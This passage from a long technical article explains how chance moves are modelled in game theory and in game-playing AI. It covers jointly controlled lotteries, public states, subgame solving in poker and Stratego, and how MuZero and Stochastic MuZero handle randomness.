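- If Player 2 sees the coin but not Player 1's move, the chance move is public and the linear program works.
- If Player 2 sees Player 1's move but not the coin, all the information sets are connected and the condition fails.

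The game between the student and the professor is an example of the last situation, because the professor sees the colour but not the type. It is small enough to solve easily, but larger games of the same form may be hard to solve.

They also tested Goofspiel, in which players bid secretly on prize cards that the dealer reveals publicly. With five prize cards, the game has 1.2 million information sets and 36 million relevant pairs of sequences. A commercial linear programming solver needed about 200 gigabytes of memory, 90 minutes of preparation and more than 20 minutes per iteration. A regret-minimisation method that builds on Farina and Sandholm's analysis took about six seconds per iteration, and after four minutes its solution violated the constraints by no more than 0.01.

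### Can the players toss the coin themselves?

If players could always produce their own random events, as they can in many games, a chance node would be a convenience and could hardly make a problem harder. For example, two players can each secretly write down 0 or 1, then add the numbers, counting 1 + 1 as 0. If either player chooses with equal probabilities, the result is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other writes, so when both do so, neither can bias the result alone. Game theorists call this a *jointly controlled lottery*.

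A lottery like this can deal the cards in Kuhn poker. Each player writes a number from 1 to 6, and an umpire adds the two, subtracts 6 if the sum is above 6, and looks up the deal with that number. The umpire shows each player only their own card. A player who knows one of the two numbers knows nothing about the deal if the other number is random. Player 1 can secure the usual −1/18 by writing a random number and then playing the usual optimal strategy, and Player 2 can hold Player 1 to −1/18 in the same way, so the value is unchanged. The tree has 36 × 5 = 180 leaves and no chance nodes.

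The lottery works only if the players randomise. In the subset sum game, Player 1 has to use a pure strategy, so Player 2 would know which number Player 1 was going to write. Player 2 could then choose a number that made the draw come out worst for Player 1. Player 1's payoff would be the minimum over the possible draws instead of the average that made the game hard.

Replacing a chance move with a lottery run by the players also works only if they don't want to rig it together. In the game with two coins, both players want to avoid two heads. If the lottery replaced the coins, an adviser could tell each player what to write so that the result was always two tails. The players would then win every time instead of three times in four, and neither would want to deviate. Removing the chance node would make the best equilibrium easier to find, but that equilibrium would belong to a different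 game.

### Players who forget

With imperfect recall, chance makes much less difference, because the problems are already hard without it. Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that finding a player's best guaranteed strategy in a two-player zero-sum game is NP-hard when players may forget, and that the pure-strategy version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) still cites these results.

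Li and colleagues give an example without chance moves, played by a team that can be treated as a single forgetful player. An opponent names two regions of a map, possibly the same one twice. Each of two team-mates sees one of the regions and picks one of three colours without hearing the other's choice. The team wins if they pick the same colour for the same region and different colours for regions that share a border. It can win every time only if the map can be coloured with three colours, and deciding whether this is possible is NP-hard.

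Even a single player without an opponent can face an NP-hard problem. The proof by Hansen and colleagues lets the player's own forgetfulness take over the work of chance. Suppose a player chooses left or right twice and can't tell the two turns apart. Left then right leads to game G, right then left leads to game G′, and two equal choices end the game with a payoff of 0. If the player goes left with probability p, each of the two games comes up with probability p(1 − p). They are equally likely whatever p is, and if both have positive payoffs, the player does best with p = 1/2. (The same trick gets a fair toss out of a bent coin.)

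Repeating the forgetful choice a few times selects one of many clauses at random. In Hansen and colleagues' construction, the player then chooses truth values for the variables in that clause without remembering which clause it is. With 8 clauses, the player gets past the choices that select the clause at most one time in eight, and can average a payoff of 1/8 only if some assignment satisfies all the clauses.

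Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that all their hardness results for games with imperfect recall still hold without chance nodes, because one extra information set, which the player visits several times without remembering earlier visits, can replace all the chance moves. Two-player zero-sum games with imperfect recall may have no equilibrium, as in the game where Ann forgets her first choice and an opponent guesses it. They show that deciding whether one exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even if the answer only has to be approximate.

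They also study an easier goal, in which the player's choice at each information set only has to be the best one given what the player does everywhere else. As with the absent-minded driver, the result depends on what a choice is assumed to affect. If it affects only the current visit (causal decision theory), a solution always exists, and finding one is PPAD-complete, about as hard as finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If it affects every visit to the same information set (evidential decision theory), a two-player game may have no solution, and deciding whether it has one is again Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

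An evidential solution always exists for a single player, but an earlier paper left open how hard it is to find. Tewolde and colleagues answer this for games with a limited number of actions per information set. Improving the choice at one information set at a time until no change helps takes polynomial time for moderate precision, but may take much longer for very high precision.

They ask whether the difference makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. But either kind of solution can be far worse than the best plan. Suppose a forgetful player faces two information sets and gets 1 for going left at both, 100 for going right at both, and 0 otherwise. Going left twice is a solution under both theories, because changing only one choice would lower the payoff to 0.

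## What does the game tree leave out about who saw what, and when?

In the classical definition, players have information sets only at their own decision nodes. While Player 1 decides whether to check or bet in Kuhn poker, the tree records what Player 1 knows but not what Player 2 knows. Player 2 may have already looked at their card or left it face down until their turn. The tree, the strategies and the value are the same either way, because Player 2 can use the card only when acting.

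The gap matters to programs that play very large games. They usually choose their moves during play by solving only the part of the game they have reached. To separate that part from the rest of the tree without making the solution wrong, a program has to account for what every player knows there, including players whose turn it isn't.

### What a waiting player knows

Kovařík and Lisý use a small betting game to show what the tree leaves out. A referee draws card A or card B and shows it to both players. Player 1 has one second to bet a dollar or give up, and then Player 2 has one second to do the same. Player 1 wins the bets if the card is A, and Player 2 wins them if it is B. A second version is the same except that Player 2 must keep their eyes closed until their turn.

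The classical tree and its information sets stay the same, since Player 2 still sees the card before acting. But Player 2 now has one second to think about the card instead of two. The players' shared knowledge also changes, because only Player 1 knows the card at first. If Player 2's eyes were open, both would know from the start that the card is A, say, and could ignore B.

A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. It is *public* if everyone learned it in a way that makes this obvious, for example by watching the dealer deal a card face up. Kovařík and colleagues describe a traveller whose friend would happily pick them up from the airport. The traveller knows this, and the friend knows that the traveller would like a lift. The traveller should still probably take a taxi unless they have talked about it.

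Public facts are always common knowledge, but players can also reach common knowledge by reasoning. In an example from *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, two players are dealt one card each, and the only possible deals are Ace–Ace, King–Ace, King–King and Queen–Queen. Nobody announces anything, so no public fact separates the four deals. But a player with a Queen knows that the other player has one too, and both can work this out, so a Queen–Queen deal is immediately common knowledge. Common knowledge doesn't separate the other three deals. After Ace–Ace, Player 2 can't rule out that Player 1 has a King, and a Player 1 with a King couldn't rule out King–King.

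### Five public states instead of twelve

A *public state* is a group of histories that share the same public information. In Kuhn poker, the betting so far determines the public state. A player acts in four of the public states (no bets yet, check, bet, and check followed by bet), and each of these contains six histories, one for each deal.

It might be possible to work out the public states from the classical tree. In 2014, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling suggested a way to give information sets to players who are waiting to move. Under their rule, two histories look the same to a player who has passed through the same information sets and made the same moves in both. Merging all overlapping sets, whichever player they belong to, then gives public states.

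In Kuhn poker the recipe goes wrong in one place. Player 2 has no information set until Player 1 has moved, so the root and all six deals look the same to Player 2, as if Player 2 hadn't noticed the deal. In limit hold'em it goes wrong repeatedly. Kovařík and colleagues followed a hand in which both players make only the standard bets. One would expect 12 public states, but the recipe gives five, and they don't line up with the rounds. Under the recipe, players who have just acted get no new information until their next turn, so the moments before and after the dealer turns up new cards look the same to them.

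A cleverer recipe would not recover public information from the classical tree, because Kovařík and colleagues draw two games that have different public information but the same tree. Kovařík and Lisý also considered letting players learn as much as the information sets allow, as early as possible, but in some games there are several ways to do this and no reason to prefer one. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* also defines public states for teams by merging, but it uses smaller sets based on observations where possible.

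### A model that keeps the observations

Kovařík and colleagues therefore build the observations into the model. Their factored-observation stochastic game (FOSG) specifies the world states, the actions, the transition function T(w, a), who acts in each state, and what each player wins at each step. It also has an observation function, which gives each player a private observation and all players the same public observation after every transition.

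The public state is the list of public observations so far. Every player's log of actions and observations contains that list, so each player can work out the current public state and knows that the others can too.

Unrolling a FOSG into a tree gives what Kovařík and colleagues call an *augmented* extensive-form game. Every player has an information set at every history, and the histories are also partitioned into public states. In Kuhn poker, each player has three information sets in each of the four public states with a decision, or 12 per player. The classical tree includes only the six at which that player acts.

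They prove two theorems about the connection:

1. Every FOSG unrolls into an augmented tree with perfect recall in which no public state contains both a history and a continuation of it. Every augmented tree with these properties comes from some FOSG.
2. Erasing the public states and the waiting players' information sets leaves a classical tree with perfect recall that a clock can run. Every classical tree of this kind comes from some FOSG.

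The information lost in converting a FOSG to a classical tree can't be recovered, because several quite different FOSGs may produce the same tree. *Modeling Uncertainty* (2025) points out that even in a FOSG, players receive only observations and have to build and update their own estimates of the state.

### Games that no clock can run

The condition about the clock excludes some games that seem unproblematic. *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2015) describes one in which a coin toss decides which of two players goes first. Each player in turn guesses whether she went first, and wins 1 if she is right. Under the game's information sets, neither player can tell, so each wins 1/2 on average whatever she guesses. But if the referee asks one player at one o'clock and the other at two, a player with a watch will always guess correctly.

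A game is *timeable* if you can assign a time to every node so that each node comes at least one unit after its parent and all nodes in an information set have the same time. The coin game is not timeable, because the heads branch puts Player 1's information set before Player 2's and the tails branch puts it after. To test any game, merge each information set into a single point and check whether the branches, followed in the direction of play, form a loop. The game is timeable if they don't, and the test takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

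The two players could guess at the same moment, unless the second gets to guess only when the first was right. In that case, a referee can usually hide the order by starting at a random time. If the first question comes at a random time from 1 to 100 and the second comes one unit later, only a question at time 1 or time 101 reveals the order, so with probability 98/100 neither player learns anything. Jakobsen and colleagues prove that every game can be approximated in this way, but the time needed can grow as a tower of powers, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, with 1 divided by the required precision at the top. With two 2s and a precision of 1/10, the tower is 2¹⁰²⁴, about 10³⁰⁸. They conclude that an untimeable game can't model any real strategic situation, because nobody could enforce its information sets.

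Kovařík and colleagues exclude these games by design, because every player in a FOSG observes something after every transition and can count the transitions. This requires each move to take exactly one unit of time, which isn't the case in many timeable games. Kovařík and Lisý give the example of a player who sneaks up on an opponent and then chooses how to attack, without knowing whether the opponent has noticed. If the opponent moves only after noticing, an unnoticed sneaker moves twice in a row, so counting the moves would reveal whether the opponent had noticed.

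The remedy is to add a dummy chance node, with a single move of probability 1, to the branch where the opponent doesn't act. This makes the two branches equally long without changing any reach probability or payoff. Padding a whole game this way can, at worst, square the number of histories.

A tree also has to put simultaneous choices in some order, and that order may affect what people choose even when the second player can't see the first player's move. In *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II*, Sudhölter, Rosenmüller and Peleg (2000) discuss a couple who each choose between a concert and a football match. Both want to end up together, but one prefers the concert and the other the match. Sudhölter, Rosenmüller and Peleg expect the couple to meet at the concert more often if everyone knows that the concert-lover chooses first, even in secret, and they cite experiments in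 support. A secret coin toss to decide who chooses first would treat the two equally, but the resulting tree has the same loop as the guessing game.

### Dealing early or dealing late

The modeller can also choose when chance moves. Suppose a single card will decide a game with a stake of 1. Player 1 wins if the card is a Queen or a King and loses if it is a Jack. Before the dealer reveals the card, Player 1 may double the stake, and Player 2 must then either resign and lose 1 or accept and play for 2. The dealer can draw the card at the start and leave it face down, or draw it at the end.

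| | Card drawn at the start | Card drawn at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance nodes | 1 | 2 |
| Decision nodes | 6 | 2 |
| Leaves | 9 | 7 |
| All nodes | 16 | 11 |
| Information sets | 2, with three nodes each | 2, with one node each |
| Subgames, besides the whole game | 0 | 3 |

Each player has the same two strategies in both trees, and the value is the same. If Player 2 accepts, they lose an average of 2 × (2/3 − 1/3) = 2/3, which is better than resigning, so Player 1 should double and win 2/3 on average. But only the tree with the late draw has perfect information, so it is the only one where we can find this result by working backwards from the leaves. The early draw puts each player's decision in an information set with three nodes, although the players don't know any less.

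Swapping the order of two moves when the later mover hasn't seen the earlier move is a standard operation on game trees. *Compactification of Extensive Game Structures and Backward Dominance Procedure* (2019) lists it as one of four operations that Thompson introduced. *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (2019) proves that two trees without payoffs allow the same behaviour exactly when such swaps, along with merging consecutive moves of the same player, can turn one tree into the other. It credits Kohlberg and Mertens with extending earlier results of this kind to games with chance moves.

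A game tree can delay a chance move until just before a player observes something that depends on it. In Kuhn poker, the dealer could give Player 2 a card only after Player 1's first move. This reduces the decision nodes from 24 to 21, because Player 1's first turn with each card is now one node instead of two. It also increases the chance nodes from one to seven, so the tree grows from 55 nodes to 58. Player 2 cannot know their card during Player 1's first move, because it has not been dealt.

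In larger games, drawing cards late keeps the tree much smaller. Two-player hold'em has 1,624,350 possible pairs of private hands, so each betting situation before the first public cards has that many histories. If the dealer had already drawn all five public cards face down, each would have 34 million times as many, about 56 trillion. The number of information sets would be the same, so a strategy would take no more memory, but a program walking the tree would repeat the same betting for every possible deal of the unseen public cards.

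### Solving part of a game during play

A chess program can analyse the current position and ignore the rest of the game, but a poker program can't analyse its own information set alone. If the program is Player 1 with a Queen and Player 2 has a Jack, Player 2's best play depends on what Player 1 would do with a King, so the program has to plan for holding a King too. It is safer to start from a whole public state, because it contains complete information sets for every player. Identifying those sets requires a model that also defines information sets for players who aren't acting.

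A public state contains many histories, so the new game needs a chance node at its root to pick one of them. The node's probabilities come from the earlier chance moves and the players' strategies so far. A *public belief state* is the public state together with each player's probabilities of holding each hand. In a poker example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), it is the word "check" plus two distributions over three cards.

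In the equilibrium of Kuhn poker where Player 1 always bets a King and bets a Jack one time in three, Player 1 has the Jack with probability 2/5 and the Queen with probability 3/5 after a check. Player 2 has the Jack with probability 3/10, the Queen with 1/5 and the King with 1/2. A program that treats these distributions as the position can search ahead much as AlphaZero does in chess and Go, using a neural network to estimate how good each position is. ReBeL (2020) and Student of Games work this way.

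The chance node at the root can be misleading. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) explains this with a coin game. Each player secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 2/3, and Player 1 wins 2/3 on average.

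Suppose Player 2 has already chosen, and a program solves Player 1's decision alone, replacing Player 2's choice with a chance node that picks heads with probability 2/3. Heads now earns 2/3 × 1 and tails earns 1/3 × 2, so every strategy looks equally good and the program might settle on always showing tails. If Player 2 notices, they will always show heads, and Player 1 will win nothing. The program treats Player 2's odds as fixed, but Player 2 can change them in response to Player 1's strategy.

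In Burch, Johanson and Bowling's *resolving gadget*, the opponent starts the new game by choosing, at each of their information sets, whether to continue or stop for a fixed payoff. That payoff is the best they could have got there against the program's old strategy, the *blueprint*. The chance node's probabilities depend only on the moves of chance and of the program's own player.

If the blueprint is the equilibrium, Player 2 loses 2/3 by stopping after either heads or tails. If Player 1 shows heads with probability q, Player 2 loses an average of q by continuing after heads and 2(1 − q) by continuing after tails. Both averages are at least 2/3 only when q = 2/3, so the solution is the equilibrium strategy.

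An exact solution of the gadget game never makes the program more exploitable than the blueprint, but it may not make the program less exploitable either. If the blueprint is a coin toss (q = 1/2), Player 2 can stop for a loss of 1/2 after heads or 1 after tails. The only solution is then q = 1/2 again, although q = 2/3 would guarantee the program more.

### Searching with and without public information

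*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) divides subgame-solving methods into *common-knowledge* methods, which include every history in the public state, and *knowledge-limited* methods, which include only some of them. The two-player poker programs could include the whole public state, which in hold'em never has more than about 1.6 million histories.

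In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, calculate that a player's information set in this game often contains a million positions, and that the set of positions consistent with common knowledge can contain 10¹⁸. Two positions that look unrelated can belong to the same common-knowledge set because nine steps of "I think that you think" connect them.

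Their program, Obscuro, follows the chain for only one step. In Kuhn poker, suppose Player 1 holds a Queen:

| What the set contains | Deals (Player 1's card first) |
| --- | --- |
| Deals that Player 1 thinks possible | QJ, QK |
| Also deals that Player 2 might think possible, as far as Player 1 knows | QJ, QK, KJ, JK |
| The whole public state | QJ, QK, KJ, JK, KQ, JQ |

Obscuro's method would keep only the four deals in the middle row. The deals it drops can matter, because Player 2's best play with a Jack depends on what Player 1 does with a King, which depends on what Player 2 does with a Queen. The method therefore has no guarantee against making a strategy worse, and Zhang and Sandholm know of a case in which its predecessor did. To save more time, Obscuro analyses a random sample of at most a few hundred of the positions it has not ruled out.

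It still beat the top-ranked human player 16 games to 4 on ordinary consumer hardware. It also scored 85% in 1,000 games against the previous best program.

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a Stratego program that chooses moves without solving subgames. A neural network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program samples arrangements from these predictions and plays out its candidate moves on each. It then adjusts its move probabilities once, the same way it did during training. In 2025 Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Its training cost a few thousand dollars. The same approach also set new records in Hanabi,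 a cooperative card game, and *dou dizhu*, a Chinese game in which two players team up against a third.

Kubicek and colleagues use the resolving gadget without writing out the subgame. A small temporary network learns when the opponent should stop or continue, and another network generates possible histories move by move, including the chance moves. In three small games, all the methods they tried improved weak blueprints, and the resolving gadget helped most. With the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc poker, the gadget made the strategy slightly more exploitable, probably because its guarantee holds only for an exact solution and the training was short and noisy.

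In games too large to measure exploitability, the programs played each other instead. A program that searched during play won more than 80% of Battleship games against one that didn't. All the subgame methods beat the single adjustment that Ataraxos makes. Despite its trap, the version that treats the opponent's past choices as fixed chance moves often beat the resolving gadget. Extra computing time helped the methods that used the whole public state, but seemed to hurt the knowledge-limited one.

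## What if a learning program does not know the chance probabilities?

The solving algorithms described so far look up the probabilities at a chance node, or at least sample from them by running a copy of the game. Many learning programs can do neither. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that a program that learns by acting in an environment usually doesn't know how likely each response from the environment is, and observes only which outcome occurred. A program playing an OpenSpiel game with implicit randomness is in the same position.

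In a one-player game, the player can accept a sure payment of 0.8 or draw a card from a deck. Two thirds of the cards are Kings and the rest are Jacks, but the player doesn't know this. After seeing the card, the player bets or passes. A bet wins 1 with a King and loses 1 with a Jack, and passing pays 0. Drawing and betting only with Kings averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3, so the player should take the 0.8.

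The simplest remedy is to estimate the probabilities by counting how often each outcome occurs. The observed share of Kings is typically off by about 0.05 after 100 draws and by about 0.01 after 2,200. The program can then put its estimates on a chance node and solve the game as usual. This method works only if the program can see the outcomes and tell them apart. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player who folds never learns which card the opponent held.

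### Learning without probabilities

A *model-free* program learns what each position or move is worth on average, without estimating the probabilities. It treats both chance and the other players as part of the environment.

One common method, *temporal difference learning*, moves an estimate part of the way towards what happened next. Suppose a program bets only with Kings and estimates the value of drawing a card at 0.5. If it moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each result, a King raises it to 0.55, and a Jack then lowers it to 0.495. The upward and downward moves balance on average when the estimate is 2/3, so it ends up fluctuating around this correct value, although the program has no information about what is in the deck. If the dealer replaces some of the Kings with Jacks, this program has to learn the average again from new draws, whereas a program that has learned the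 value of each card can recalculate from the new odds.

*On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (Guei, 2022) applies temporal difference learning to a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles on a 4 × 4 grid and equal tiles merge. After each slide, a new tile appears on a random empty cell. It is a 2 with probability 0.9 and a 4 with probability 0.1. If a program compared moves using the values of positions after the new tile appears, it would need these probabilities to average over the possible tiles. Guei's program instead learns the values of *afterstates*, the positions after a slide and before the new tile, which are chance nodes in the game tree. It picks the slide with the highest sum of points and afterstate value, which it can calculate without the probabilities.

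Chance also helps a program explore. In the game 2048, random tiles lead it into positions it wouldn't have chosen. Guei found that the tiles don't provide enough exploration on their own, though that had been one explanation for why standard ways of adding more hadn't worked. Learning improved significantly when the program started with values that were too high, which made untried positions look attractive.

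The same principle works in two-player games. In *Learning to Play Stochastic Two-player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2023) draw the random events of a training match in advance, much like von Neumann's merged chance event. They train the value of each chance node on the one outcome drawn, and over many matches these targets average out to the right value.

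The chance probabilities stay the same throughout, but an opponent who is also learning changes strategy, so an average over old games may no longer describe how that opponent plays now. This problem doesn't arise in 2048, where chance is the only other "player".

### Regret from sampled games

Regret minimisation works against changing opponents, and it can also run on sampled play. *Differential Privacy in the Extensive-Form Bandit Problem* (Pasteris, Savani and Turocy, 2026) describes the game as a tree containing only the learner's information sets, the learner's actions and the endings. An *environment* specifies what follows each action, and it covers the moves of the opponents and of chance. In Kuhn poker, for example, if Player 1 has a Queen, "check" leads either to an ending or to the decision whether to call a bet, and the opponent's card doesn't appear in the tree.

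In each game the learner observes a single path through this tree. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) argues that this is the realistic assumption, because observing more would require knowing what the opponent would have done in positions that never came up.

One sampled path is enough for an unbiased estimate. As in outcome sampling, the probabilities of chance and the opponent cancel, so the learner divides only by the probability of its own moves. Suppose Player 1 bets a Queen one time in four against an opponent who plays at random. The estimate for betting is then four times the payoff in each hand where Player 1 bets a Queen, and zero in every other hand. Player 1 holds a Queen in a third of the hands and wins 1/2 on average by betting it, so the mean estimate is 1/3 × 1/4 × 4 × 1/2 = 1/6, the same value that CFR computed from the full tree.

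If Player 1 bets a Queen only one time in 100, the multiplier is 100 and the estimates become very noisy. Pasteris and colleagues add a small number to the divisor. Adding 0.04, for example, lowers the multiplier from 100 to 20 but introduces a slight bias.

Pasteris and colleagues cite an earlier method whose total regret after T games is at most of order √(HAT), where payoffs run from 0 to 1, A is the learner's total number of actions across all information sets, and H is the largest number of decisions the learner makes in one game. In Kuhn poker, Player 1 has A = 12 and H = 2. Leaving aside the constant factor, the bound on average regret falls to 0.01 on the game's original payoff scale after about 3.8 million games. With thirteen cards, A is 52 and this takes about 16.6 million games. The number of games grows only about fourfold while the number of possible deals grows 26-fold, from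 6 to 156, because chance outcomes add to the bound only if the learner can observe them.

The method of Pasteris and colleagues assumes that the learner knows its own tree, though not the probabilities or the payoffs. The algorithm uses the tree to set its starting probabilities, choosing each action in proportion to the number of plans that continue from it. With a Queen, two plans begin with a check and one with a bet, so the starting probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. A learner that doesn't know that a bet can follow a check can't count these plans, but it can add each information set to its tree the first time it gets there. Côme Fiegel and colleagues showed in 2023 that learning this way takes about H times as many games, up to logarithmic factors, where H is 2 in Kuhn poker.

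The guarantee from Pasteris and colleagues covers only environments fixed in advance, which include chance with any odds but not an opponent who reacts to the learner. *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2025) handles opponents who react by turning the game into a repeated choice of a path through a network. Regret bounds also concern a player's average strategy, whereas *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) aims to make the latest strategy itself approach equilibrium, and extends its method to extensive-form games with random transitions.

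### A planner that expects one outcome

A purely model-free program can't look ahead because it has no way to predict the next position. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns to predict it. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, used the rules of the game to search ahead. MuZero replaces those rules with a neural network that takes a position and an action and returns exactly one next position.

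In the card game, this leaves a single position after "draw", whichever card comes up. The network can still learn what each sequence of actions earned on average, but that depends on who played the training games:

| How the planner treats the card | Calculation | Value of drawing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a chance node with the right odds | 2/3 × max(1, 0) + 1/3 × max(−1, 0) | 2/3 |
| One next position, trained on a player who bets only with Kings | max(1, 0) | 1 |
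| One next position, trained on a player who ignores the card | max(2/3 − 1/3, 0) | 1/3 |

In the second row, every bet in the training games won because the player had a King each time. The planner calculates that it can draw, bet and win 1, so it turns down the 0.8. But those wins depended on having a King, which the planner can't choose. In the third row, the planner undervalues drawing and would accept as little as 0.5 instead.

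*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identified this bias, but found that MuZero still did surprisingly well in random environments. Part of the reason is its search method, *Monte Carlo tree search*, which runs through the tree many times, returns most often to promising moves, and values each position by the average of the estimates found there and below. In the second row of the table, the network's own estimate for drawing is the correct 2/3, because that is what drawing earned in the training games. The first run therefore gives drawing a value of 2/3, which makes the search unlikely to return to it. If the search does return and tries betting, it adds an estimate of 1 to the average. The average is then 5/6 after two runs, which already exceeds 0.8, and about 0.97 after ten. So the correct estimate helps the planner at first, but more searching can make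 its decision worse.

### Putting chance into the search

Nondeterministic MuZero adds chance to the game as a player, in both the neural network and the search tree. It is designed for two-player zero-sum games with perfect information, such as backgammon. In experiments, it learned effective strategies and an accurate model of the game.

Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2022), in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, introduced Stochastic MuZero, which splits each step in two. One network function predicts the afterstate that follows an action, with no randomness. Another predicts the value of the afterstate and the probabilities of the chance outcomes. A third takes the afterstate and one outcome and returns the next position. Each run of the search then works as follows:

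1. At a decision node, the program chooses the action with the highest score. The score is the average result so far plus a bonus for actions that the network favours and the search has rarely tried.
2. The action leads to an afterstate, which is a chance node. Here the program ignores scores and draws an outcome using the predicted probabilities.
3. On reaching a node that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and asks the network for its value.
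4. The program includes this value in the running average of every node on the path.

The program averages over chance outcomes automatically because it draws them in proportion to their probabilities. Of 30 runs that pass through the chance node in the card game, about 20 draw a King and 10 a Jack. Once the search has found the right action for each card, new runs average (20 × 1 + 10 × 0)/30 = 2/3. If the program also used scores to choose outcomes at the chance node, it would keep returning to the King, and the average would approach 1, as if the player could pick the card. Choosing the outcome with the lowest value would instead model the hostile Nature of Wald's theory.

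The program also has to learn what the outcomes are, since nobody labels them. During training, an encoder network assigns one of a fixed set of codes to the observation that followed each afterstate. In the card game, Kings might get code 7 and Jacks code 19. The afterstate function learns to predict the probability of each code. During a search there is no future observation to encode, so the program draws a code according to the predicted probabilities.

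*Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021) used similar codes for everything that happens between a player's turns, including the opponent's moves. In chess, the method beat a version of MuZero that learned from recorded games. But it treats the opponent as a chance player, which is risky if the opponent can adapt.

### Results in 2048, backgammon and Go

Schrittwieser (2022) reports in a blog post that Stochastic MuZero played Go as well as ordinary MuZero, and that its model correctly learned a single outcome after each move in Go. In backgammon the model learned 21 outcomes, the number of different rolls of two dice. It also beat the Grandmaster setting of the program GNUbg while searching far fewer positions. GNUbg looks three moves ahead, with about 20 legal moves per position and 21 possible rolls between moves, so it considers about 20 × 21 × 20 × 21 × 20 ≈ 3.5 million positions.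 The settings in *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022) specify 1,600 runs of the search per move.

In the game 2048, Stochastic MuZero was much stronger than ordinary MuZero and averaged about 510,000 points with a learned model. According to the paper's abstract, it matched or exceeded the state of the art. But Guei lists an earlier program with an average of 609,104, and his own reached 625,377. These programs had the advantage of knowing the rules. Guei's program learns its values without the tile probabilities, but it uses those probabilities to look ahead when it plays.

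The pseudocode also includes settings for Leduc poker, where much of what looks random to the program is hidden information, such as the opponent's card. The program again makes 1,600 runs per move. The reason given in the code is the large number of chance outcomes. Like CFR, the program tracks its average strategy, using a second network.

An overview from August 2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still presents Stochastic MuZero as the extension of MuZero to random environments.

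### When there are many outcomes

A turn in backgammon leads to about 20 × 21 = 420 positions, and two turns lead to about 176,000. *Expectiminimax*, the classical search method for such games, examines all of these positions and works backwards, averaging at chance nodes. Monte Carlo tree search follows one sampled outcome at a time, but sampling makes its averages noisy. For example, a double six has probability 1/36, so the chance of not seeing one in 36 rolls is about 36%.

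*Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) combines the two approaches in *Unbounded Expectiminimax*. The network first quickly estimates the value of every outcome of a chance node. Each run then explores one sampled outcome further, but the node's value is always the exact average of the latest estimates, weighted by probability. Suppose the network values a Jack at 0.1 in the card game, and the first run draws a King and finds it is worth 1. The chance node's value is then 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.7, whereas an average of sampled results would be 1.

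They tested the methods on eight games, including backgammon, with 10 seconds per move and 1,800 matches per game for each method. The opponent was a version of Expectiminimax that ran faster by evaluating positions in parallel. Scores are wins minus losses per 100 matches. *Completion* means that the program keeps track of moves whose result is already certain:

| Search method | Without completion | With completion |
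| --- | --- | --- |
| Unbounded Expectiminimax | −2.7 | +6.8 |
| Expectiminimax | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Monte Carlo tree search with a learned evaluation | −7.2 | −6.8 |
| The same, but with one value per sequence of actions | −19.3 | |
| Monte Carlo tree search with random playouts | −55.7 | |

The fourth method ignores which outcome occurred when it values later actions, like the planner in the third row of the card-game table. The first two methods need the chance probabilities for their averages, while Monte Carlo tree search only needs a way to draw outcomes. Unbounded Expectiminimax also chooses moves differently from Monte Carlo tree search, so exact averages can't explain the whole gap between them. Most of Unbounded Expectiminimax's advantage over ordinary Expectiminimax came from Azul, Kingdomino and Shogun, and in backgammon the difference was within the margin of error.

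With one second per move, Monte Carlo tree search did better when it could stop at a chance node and use the network's value for it (−11.1) than when it always had to continue to the next decision (−16.5). At 10 seconds the difference was small. A learned value for an afterstate already averages over the chance outcomes, so it helps most when there is too little time to examine them individually.

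A learned model also has to represent the chance outcomes. Stochastic MuZero used 32 codes for them in all its experiments. That is enough for the 21 rolls in backgammon and for the tiles in 2048, where a 2 or a 4 appears in one of at most 15 empty cells, giving at most 30 outcomes. But from one player's point of view, the first three public cards in Texas hold'em can come up in 19,600 ways. With 32 codes, the model would have to treat many of these as the same outcome, much as abstraction groups similar hands.

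Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle*, varied the number of outcomes directly. They trained a relative of Stochastic MuZero to fit randomly drawn blocks into an 8 × 8 grid. When the program could choose between two blocks each turn, training converged after 160 rounds. With any two of four new block shapes added, it never converged. But the number of outcomes can't be the whole explanation, because some shapes are also harder to place. The T-shaped block slowed training more than the U- and V-shaped ones, although all three have the same number of orientations. Training was also faster when the program could see upcoming blocks, even though the probabilities of drawing them stayed the same.

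## Can randomness be modelled without a chance player?

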